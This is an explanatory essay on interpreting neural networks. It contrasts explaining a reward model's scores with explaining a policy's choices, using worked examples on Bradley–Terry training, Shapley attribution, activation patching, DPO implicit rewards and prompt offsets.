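# Why explaining a scoring function differs from explaining a decision-maker

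## Scorers, decision-makers and three ways of explaining them

Some neural networks output a number that rates their input. Others output a choice, such as a chess move, a steering command or the next word of a sentence. The two kinds often work together, as in chatbot training. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. The chatbot might write reply A, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a firm one", or reply B, "That depends on how you like your eggs." A second network, the reward model, takes the question with each reply and returns 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B. During training, developers use such numbers to make replies like A more likely. After training, the chatbot writes its replies word by word without the reward model, and its output contains no rating.

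An explanation of the reward model's output has to say what raised or lowered a number, while an explanation of the chatbot's output has to say why it was selected over the alternatives. A *scorer* is a network, or part of one, that outputs a single number rating its input. A *decision-maker* is a network, or a system built on one, whose output is a choice among actions.

### What the networks learn from

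In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. Nobody can write down a formula for the quality of a chatbot's reply, so developers train a network, the *reward model*, to produce the number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes what became the standard procedure. Hired labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each recording which of two replies was preferred. The researchers took a language model, removed the last layer, which turns internal activity into words, and trained the rest to output one number that is higher for the preferred reply. The data contain only the order of the replies, not target scores, and the order is noisy, since the labellers agreed with one another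 about 73% of the time. The same design is now standard for models that take in images as well as text, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026).

Other scorers look much the same from the outside. A *classifier* outputs a score for a category, such as spam, and learns from correctly labeled examples. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, programmers usually build a reward model from ordinary classifier code with a single output. A *verifier* judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. One common kind learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong, and predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the solution will end in the correct answer. Another kind learns from marks on individual steps.

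A *value head* is the output of an agent's network that predicts the total reward the agent will collect from the current state onward. Developers train it on the totals the agent actually collects, so its targets change whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

These scorers differ more in their training than in their architecture. A standard reward model learns only from its output at the last token of a reply, and Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how well one scores unfinished replies. Given only the first half of each reply, a reward model built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B picked the better of two replies 51.1% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 92.6% for complete replies. Nikulkov then added terms to the training that pull the output at every earlier token towards the final score. Accuracy on half-replies rose to 84.7%, while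 accuracy on complete replies was almost unchanged at 92.5%. The reward model had become approximately a value head, because its output halfway through a reply now estimated the final score. Unlike the score of a finished reply, that estimate depends on who writes the rest.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A chatbot is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and each action is a token. Its developers train it first to predict text, then to imitate good replies, and then to earn reward.

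AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, combines a scorer and a policy in one network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 20-layer body shared by two heads. The value head estimates the outcome of the game, and the policy head gives a probability for every move. Both learn from games the system plays against itself. The value head learns to predict the result (−1, 0 or 1), while the policy head, as *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes, learns to match the move probabilities from a search through possible continuations.

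### The arithmetic of scores and choices

The last step of a scorer is usually simple. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, the final activation *h*, and the score head computes

r = w·h + b

where *w* is the head's weight vector, the same for every input once training ends, and *b* is a constant. The vector *w* is also the axis on which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, bases its tools. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example. Let w = (0.8, 0.3, 1.0) and b = −0.2. If reply A produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), then r(A) = 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.6. If reply B produces h = (1, 1, −0.3), then r(B) = 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6.

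The Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two such scores into a prediction about a human judge:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference here is 1.0, so the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. Training adjusts the network to lower −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all the pairs. If the labeller picked A, this pair contributes a loss of 0.31; if the labeller picked B, it contributes 1.31. Scores of 101.6 and 100.6 would have given the same prediction and loss, because both depend only on the difference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT researchers set it by shifting the scores so that the example answers written by labellers averaged zero.

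A policy network ends in many numbers instead of one. It computes a *logit* z for each available action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Suppose the candidates for the first word of the reply are "Seven", "About" and "That", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit of "That" rises from 0 to 2, the probability of "Seven" drops to 0.42, although its own logit has not changed. An explanation of why the chatbot began with "Seven" would miss this effect if it were based only on the logit of "Seven".

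With two options, softmax reduces to σ of the difference between their logits, which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. But in a reward model the formula gives the chance that a person will prefer reply A, while in a policy it gives the chance that the network itself will produce the word.

### How a score becomes a choice

A score leads to an action only through a further rule. The simplest rule is a threshold, as when a mail filter deletes whatever its classifier scores above 0.9. Even with a fixed threshold, the same scores can lead to opposite decisions, depending on how the rule uses them. Suppose a verifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.7 at four points in a solution. The average is 0.71, which clears a threshold of 0.5. A stricter rule, which Lambert also lists, flags a solution if any single value falls below the threshold, so it would flag this one for the 0.4.

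If there are few enough options to list, a system can score them all and choose the one with the highest score. A question has too many possible replies to list, so a chatbot can instead write *n* candidates and return the one that the reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-*n* sampling, and its result depends on both the scores and which candidates the chatbot happened to write.

A related method, rejection sampling, keeps the highest-scoring replies as new training material. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four replies to each. The best replies to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best five of all twenty replies instead selects two replies to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best reply scored only 0.6. Choosing the best reply to each prompt requires only a ranking of the replies to that prompt, while choosing the best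 overall requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change how its replies compare.

Developers can also train a policy on the score, which is how the egg-boiling chatbot learned from its reward model. For InstructGPT, the researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that shifts the policy towards higher-scoring replies, and subtracted a penalty from the score for straying from the starting model. After training, developers can switch off the reward model. An explanation of its scores then describes what training rewarded, which is only indirect evidence about how the chatbot computes any particular reply.

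Large systems mix these routes. In AlphaZero, the policy head guides which continuations the search examines, and the value head rates the positions where they end. The system then plays the move that the search visited most often (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020), so neither head determines the move on its own.

### Attribution, probes and patching

Researchers use much the same tools on both kinds of network. *Attribution* methods assign each input feature or internal component a share of an output. A gradient method measures how fast the output would change if one feature changed very slightly. Occlusion blanks out a feature and measures how much the output changes.

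Occlusion and gradients can both mislead even in very small cases. Suppose a scorer gives a reply 1 point if it contains a source or a worked example, and no extra point for having both: r = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where each x is 1 if the item is present and 0 if not. For a reply with both, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns zero to each. The gradient is also zero because the score is capped at 1. Both methods therefore give no credit to the items that earned the point. If the scorer instead requires both items, r = x₁x₂, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0. Occlusion then assigns 1 to each, a total of 2 for a score of 1.

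The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, repairs the bookkeeping. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each adds to the output, and averages over all the orders in which this could happen. For n features,

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. In the either-will-do scorer, the item that comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages ½. In the both-required scorer, the item that comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages ½ again. The shares now sum to the score, as they always do when the output with nothing revealed is zero. The price is that two scorers with opposite logic receive the same explanation.

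The result also depends on what "known" means. Common software fills in a hidden feature as though it were independent of the others, which can create inputs that never occur. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) instead average over the situations the agent could actually be in. In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid sees its coordinates x and y. The total reward for heading north from its four squares is 8, 8, 9 and 9, so the expected value is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. Learning that y = 1 leaves only the two squares worth 8, a change of −0.5. The change is the same if x is already known, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5. This correctly explains the change in the prediction, but north is the best move from all four squares, so knowing y doesn't change what the agent does.

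Attribution can establish how an output depends on features, relative to a stated way of removing them, but it does not show the steps between the features and the output. A plausible-looking map is also poor evidence that the method has found anything. McGrath and colleagues cite a test in which explanations of a trained and an untrained network were visually indistinguishable.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal activations. McGrath and colleagues used one to test whether AlphaZero represents the "bishop pair" (one player still having both bishops). They fitted a predictor σ(w·z + b), where z is the list of 16,384 activations at the end of a layer and the target is 1 if the player has the pair and 0 if not. High accuracy on new positions means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the property.

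Controls are essential because a flexible enough predictor can find almost anything in 16,384 numbers. The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to random targets and to the raw board, which already contains every fact about the position. If a probe does better on a layer than on the raw board, the network has put the property into a more accessible form. This doesn't establish that the network uses the property, and the researchers say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

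*Activation patching* addresses that gap by intervening on a model's internal activations. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The researcher first runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its saved Eiffel Tower value. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 is the plain Colosseum run and 1 is the Eiffel Tower run. If the difference is 3 for the Eiffel Tower run, −2 for the plain Colosseum run and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

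A large effect is causal evidence, which no probe accuracy can supply. A null result is harder to interpret, because a component can be essential even when restoring it changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, is therefore too quick to take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a thought experiment in which a component works only when two earlier components both carry the right signal. Restoring one of the two has no effect because the other is still wrong. Patching in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, would spoil one of them and show that it is needed. If one earlier component is enough, restoring either has an effect and spoiling either has none. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient and spoiling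 tests whether it is necessary, so a researcher who runs only one test may miss part of a mechanism.

The results also hold only for the chosen prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so a component that detects landmarks behaves identically in both runs, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the landmark's name gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in another landmark.

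### Which quantity to explain

Each of these methods needs a *target of explanation*, the quantity whose causes it reports. The patching example already had a contrast between "Paris" and "Rome", but a reward model returns a single score for each reply. The researcher has to decide whether to explain that score or something computed from it, and the choice greatly affects the explanation. For the two egg-boiling replies, the linear head gives each entry of *h* an exact share of A's score and an exact share of A's lead over B. One can also set an entry to zero for reply A and see which reply a best-of-two rule would then return.

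| Entry of *h* | Share of A's score (1.6) | Share of A's lead over B (1.0) | Reply returned if the entry is zero for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | +0.8 | B |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | A |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | A |

The constant *b* supplies the remaining −0.2 of A's score and cancels out of the lead. Entry 1 contributes more than three times as much as entry 3 to the score, but the two contribute equally to the lead. The user sees a different reply only if entry 1 is removed. All three columns are correct, but each on its own would give a reader a different idea of what matters.

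Explaining the choice of reply may also leave its outcome unexplained. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign completely explains which way the agent turns but has no effect on how soon it arrives.

There are three main candidates for what an explanation should account for. The first is the score itself, because that is what the scorer computes and passes on. The second is the ranking that the scores produce, and therefore the differences between them, because a reward model learns from comparisons. The third is the decision and its consequences, because a score affects the world only through what some system does with it.

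## The case for explaining the score itself

Occlusion, Shapley values and activation patching all explain a number, and they work the same way whatever the number is for. The Shapley formula accepts any function v(C), whether its output is a reward model's rating of an egg recipe or a chess network's logit for a knight move. On this view, scorers need no special treatment, because a researcher can run the same code on a score as on a policy's logit.

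If anything, a scorer is easier to explain than a language model. A language model's last layer has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. To explain why a chatbot began its reply with "Seven", we must first choose whether to explain that token's logit or its lead over some other token. A reward model has only one fixed head vector, *w*, so we can explain all its scores in the same terms.

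A developer can also use the same score with a threshold, best-of-*n* sampling or PPO, and an explanation of the score is relevant to all three. An explanation of why one reply beat three others holds only for those four replies, and a developer who inspects a reward model before training a chatbot on it doesn't yet know which replies the chatbot will write.

### Objectives and the means of achieving them

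A more ambitious argument is that scorers will stay readable after policies have become too complicated to follow. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, illustrate it with an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. The objective is easier to describe than the route, and Michaud and colleagues think this may be true of capable systems in general. They think human objectives are too complicated to write down by hand, but they expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly while agents quickly grow more complex. The advantage of reading the reward function should therefore increase over time.

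When an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimise it. A developer can tell these causes apart by inspecting the reward function directly, and can do so before any agent exists.

The argument is provably right in some settings. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs one from a logic puzzle. The agent receives a formula made of clauses such as "u₁ or u₂ or not u₃", all of which must be true. It can give up immediately for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables to true or false one by one and earn 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Computing the reward only requires plugging in the values, which a circuit of fixed depth can do for a formula of any length. The best first move, however, depends on whether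 any satisfying assignment exists. That problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

The same paper shows that the argument doesn't extend to every scorer. In a second setting, the agent receives a diagram of logic gates and picks one gate to evaluate at each step. The reward is 1 if the final gate outputs "true". Both the reward and the best policy are easy to compute, since the agent can see which gates have known inputs. Predicting the total reward from the start is much harder because it requires working out the whole circuit's output, and researchers widely believe that no shallow, highly parallel computation can do this in general. A value head has to make this kind of prediction, so its score can be harder to compute than the choice of action.

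These theorems concern true reward functions in constructed problems, and a function that is easy to compute can still be hard for a person to read. The bigger difficulty is that a reward model for language is itself a large language model with its last layer replaced, rather than a short rule like "all clauses hold". Rating "seven minutes for a soft yolk" above "two minutes for a soft yolk" requires some information about eggs, and rating a proof requires following its reasoning. As chatbots write more sophisticated replies, the networks that score them must encode more knowledge too, so it is far from obvious that the gap Michaud and colleagues predict will appear. In their own experiments, even reward networks for simple games had learned rules quite different from the intended ones.

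### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A defender of the score can reply that we don't need to read the network if we can list its outputs. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the complete reply, and sorted the replies by score. There were about 128,000 replies for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Google's Gemma 2.

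Two models from the same developer produced very different lists. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The bottom of the Gemma list is mostly violent words, slurs and profanity, while the bottom of the Llama list is mostly fragments of code. Both lists have words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that labellers reject, but the training data are too poorly documented to check.

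In all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. For the "greatest thing" prompt, scores rise with a word's emotional positivity, and in eight of the ten models they rise more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. When the prompt asks for the worst thing ever, negative words score higher, but the steeper slope moves to the negative side in only five models. Many tokens are bad answers to both questions and a few, such as "depends", are good answers to both, so the "best" and "worst" scores aren't mirror images.

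Common words also tend to score higher than rare ones, which is odd for a measure of quality. The effect is significant in all ten models when the prompt asks for the "best" thing. But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The bias is well supported for "worst" but doubtful for "best".

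To compare the scores with human opinion, the researchers used 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 people on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of topics from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings agreed with the human ranking at 0.29 on average and with one another at 0.55. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, and one put "Sports bra" first. People ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,000 topics, while the models ranked it at about 6,591 on average. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to either.

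This is good evidence that scores are useful. Christian and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of looking at which tokens a fine-tuned chatbot assigns the highest probability, and mostly got words like "The" and "A", which are sensible ways to begin a sentence but reveal little about values. They note that other prompts might have worked better. The search of the reward models covered every token, so it also found problems without anyone having to anticipate them.

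Some evidence, however, counts against using the *raw* score. The average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another, and the spreads also differed greatly, so the researchers compared how the models ranked the tokens.

One-token replies also have limits, because reward models are trained on full replies and a lone word is unusual input. A low score for a word alone doesn't show how the model would rate a sentence containing it. A word that would be offensive as an answer to "the greatest thing ever" can be appropriate in a history lesson. The search can't show how much accuracy affects the score relative to tone, or whether a mistake in the third paragraph of a reply would lower it.

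The researchers couldn't test every longer reply, so they used a method that repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to predict which swaps will raise or lower the score. For the smaller Gemma-based model, it found a three-token reply, "LIFE" with some formatting and punctuation, that scored 9.4. The best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. Many of the high-scoring longer replies were ungrammatical and full of emojis. These results show what the scorer rewards when any text can be submitted. A chatbot would be unlikely to write most of these replies, so they are weaker evidence about what training on the score would produce.

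The follow-up study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines where the scores come from, using 54 prompts and standard psychological word lists. Llama-based reward models ranked "agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models favoured "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends". The language models they were built from already had the same bias. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical settings and the same 77,000 human comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

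This weakens the argument from simple objectives. Even if human preferences are fairly stable and compact, the score reflects both those preferences and whatever it inherits from the underlying language model. The inherited part need not stay simple as language models grow.

### The reward inside a policy

The claim that scorers and policies need the same treatment has a stronger, mathematical version, which is that every policy already *is* a scorer. The argument starts from the goal of PPO training, a high reward r minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy π_ref, normally the chatbot before this stage. For a prompt x, training tries to maximise the average, over replies y written by the policy π, of

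r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. Now define a policy π* that multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total before rescaling. Substituting this into the average gives β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best possible policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

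r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is a *prompt offset*, which depends only on the prompt and so shifts the scores of all replies to that prompt equally. We can recover the rest of the reward, β log(π/π_ref), from the policy and the reference. Researchers call this term the policy's *implicit reward*.

Suppose the egg-boiling chatbot could give only two replies, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and β = 1. If the rewards are 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, the best policy gives A with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.60. The implicit rewards are log(0.40/0.2) ≈ 0.70 for A and log(0.60/0.8) ≈ −0.30 for B. Each is the original reward minus an offset of 0.90, so the difference between them is still 1.0. But the chatbot is still more likely to write B, which has the lower reward. The implicit reward measures how training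 changed the probability of a reply, so it can't by itself explain why the chatbot writes what it does, which also depends on what the reference policy would have written.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula into a training method, DPO. They put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the chatbot directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. The offset cancels because the loss uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the method loses no generality, because any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward up to a prompt offset.

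An implicit reward seems to come with its own attribution. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward splits exactly into one share per token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that these shares may be unreliable for judging unfinished reasoning, because training fits only the total for the whole solution to whether the answer was correct and doesn't ensure that the running total is accurate partway through. Nikulkov found a similar problem when testing a standard reward model on half-replies.

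The formula also applies to two models that share no training history. In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained on an unknown reward, and computed that reward for every token. The raw log-ratios were of little use because the largest ones belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, while a word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 gets only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives about 0.000003 for the junk token and 0.35 for the word. With this correction, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, in line with the earlier results. But the corrected quantity is no longer a pure score, since it depends partly on how often the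 models would choose each token.

### Two scorers from the same data

The scorer contained in a policy often behaves differently from a reward model trained on the same comparisons. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model averages 55.4, while an explicit reward model of the same size and family averages 64.7. Those two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same datasets. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower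 by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

The implicit model is also a policy, but it doesn't seem to need to learn to write good replies in order to recognise them, so having a harder job probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than producing one. The researchers trained both kinds of model to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit model ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When asked to produce routes, the implicit model produced no correct ones.

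The arithmetic of the implicit reward explains how this can happen. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the route's implicit reward goes up a great deal, but in practice the policy will still never write it. The experiment rules out the tempting explanation and clearly shows that the same network can score routes well without choosing the correct ones. Someone who studied only its scores would conclude that it had mastered the task.

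Razin and colleagues' own explanation lies in the last step of the computation. The two models can share the same data, loss and starting language model. The explicit one applies a linear head to the final activation *h* of the whole reply, and the implicit one uses the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Assume for simplicity that training changes only the last layer. After one training step on a winning and a losing reply, the explicit score of some new reply changes in proportion to

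h(new) · [ h(winner) − h(loser) ]

The words of the new reply matter only through *h*. Language models tend to produce similar activations for replies with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the winner gains too.

Suppose the implicit model is trained on replies that are one token long. The loss depends on the winner's logit minus the loser's logit, so a training step changes the last-layer weights of only those two tokens. If neither "Certainly" nor "Never" appeared in the training replies, the difference between their implicit rewards starts at zero and stays there. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen tokens remains at 50% however long training lasts, while an explicit model can do much better if its activations are well organised. With longer replies, training can do harm, because tokens that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability. Making the winner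 more likely can make its paraphrases less likely, and making the loser less likely can make its paraphrases more likely.

The researchers checked this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree, and the agreeing reply always won. Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of the same replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrase almost always. The researchers trained the whole network in this experiment and the ones below, so the result doesn't depend on the simplifying assumption.

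The results are more mixed on more realistic data. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, and then on a set of mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
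| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where two models that were indistinguishable on their own test set differed by 47 points on mathematics from another source. In the third row, the implicit models instead led by ten points on subjects the training data didn't cover. Reliance on particular tokens doesn't account for that advantage, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it. But it does mean that the implicit reward is not just a degraded version of the explicit one.

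The difference also appears in the chatbots that developers train. Lin and colleagues used an explicit and an implicit reward model to label new comparisons for further rounds of DPO on a small Gemma chatbot. After two rounds, the chatbot beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time when trained on the explicit model's labels and 11.1% of the time when trained on the implicit model's.

Treating scoring functions and decision-makers alike is therefore justified when choosing tools, since a researcher can compute attributions or patch activations for an explicit score, a logit or an implicit reward without changing the method. The findings transfer much less well. Even if an explanation shows that a reward model responds to agreement, a policy trained on the same comparisons may respond to the particular words people used to agree.

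## The case for explaining the ranking instead of the score

A reward model usually learns only from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so its training data contain no information about how high its scores for that prompt should be overall. Explaining a single score can therefore mean explaining something that training did not determine. Explaining the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt avoids this problem.

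### Two reward models with the same preferences

Suppose a reward model computes

r(x, y) = 3u(x) + v(y)

where u(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the word "please" and 0 if not, and v(y) rates the reply. Let v be 1.6 for egg-boiling reply A and 0.6 for reply B. If the user says "please", the scores are 4.6 and 3.6. A second reward model computes r'(x, y) = −3u(x) + v(y), which gives −1.4 and −2.4. Both models put A ahead by 1.0, so both predict that a labeller will pick A with probability 0.73, and both incur the same loss whichever reply the labeller picks. The same is true for every other prompt and pair of replies, so no amount of comparison data can favour one model over the other.

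Deleting "please" from the prompt lowers the first model's score for A from 4.6 to 1.6 and raises the second model's from −1.4 to 1.6, so occlusion assigns the word +3 in the first model and −3 in the second. The gradient with respect to u also flips sign between the models. So does the Shapley value, which is +1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second if half of all prompts contain "please" and the word is independent of everything else. These explanations suggest that the first model rewards polite users and the second penalizes them, yet both models always rank the replies the same way.

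The second model is the first plus a prompt offset, f(x) = −6u(x). Any other offset would also cancel:

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. This allows much more freedom than a single arbitrary constant would, because the zero level can vary with the prompt in any way.

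The offset doesn't change the ideal chatbot either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that r and r + f have the same best policy under the usual training objective. The formula for that policy divides each reply's weight by Z(x), the total for the prompt. The offset multiplies both by e^(f/β), so it cancels.

The attribution of a score difference is the same for both models. A's lead over B is v(A) − v(B), which doesn't contain u, so "please" gets zero. Explaining the difference leaves out only the part of the prompt's effect that is the same for both replies. Suppose instead that u(x) is 1 if the user asks for a short answer, and that the model subtracts 2 points from long replies to such users. If A is long and B is short, A's lead is 1.0 without the request and −1.0 with it. The request contributes −2 to the lead, whatever offset the model adds.

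Leaving the prompt out of the explanation of a single score does not always remove the effect of the arbitrary offset. If the prompt stays fixed, the offset doesn't affect gradients and occlusion for the words of the reply, but it may affect Shapley values. Suppose that replies to polite prompts always begin with "Of course", other replies never do, and the phrase adds nothing to the score in either model. A Shapley method that averages over inputs that really occur, as Beechey and colleagues recommend, still treats "Of course" as evidence that the prompt was polite. If half of all prompts are polite, the offset therefore gives the phrase +0.75 in the first model and −0.75 in the second.

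### Offsets in real reward models

Reward models score replies to some prompts much higher than replies to others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies with human ratings, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings it was about zero, meaning that people's average rating was about the same from one prompt to the next.

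Some of this variation must come from the replies, so not all of it is a prompt offset in the strict sense. Replies to the same question resemble each other, and their scores still clustered substantially by original prompt when the same generic instruction replaced every prompt.

A defender of the score can correctly object that a trained network's weights determine its scores. If deleting "please" lowers the score by 3, that is a fact about the network, and it matters if a system compares scores across prompts. But the effect could change with retraining, and no choice between replies to the same prompt depends on it. It would also mislead someone who wants to know what the labellers' judgements taught the model. The dispute is partly about whether the explanation should describe one particular network or what its training data support.

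The offset also causes trouble when developers combine reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of five models, for example by taking the median. If three models have offsets of −10, 0 and 10 for some prompt and otherwise differ by a point or two, the median is always the middle model's score, and the other two have no influence. The researchers therefore added a small penalty on the square of r(winner) + r(loser), which pushes the sum of the two scores towards zero. For the egg-boiling replies, it would move 1.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and −0.5 without changing A's lead. It would also remove the +3 and −3 for "please". The penalty gives the score a definite zero for each prompt, but that zero doesn't come from anything the labellers judged.

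The same experiments reveal a weakness in the case for rankings. At each of three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then used further seeds to turn each into five reward models. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet in both summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different candidates first out of 16 more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties, but the training comparisons didn't determine the ranking of every set of replies. Prompt offsets don't affect the attribution of a score difference, but retraining the model can still change it.

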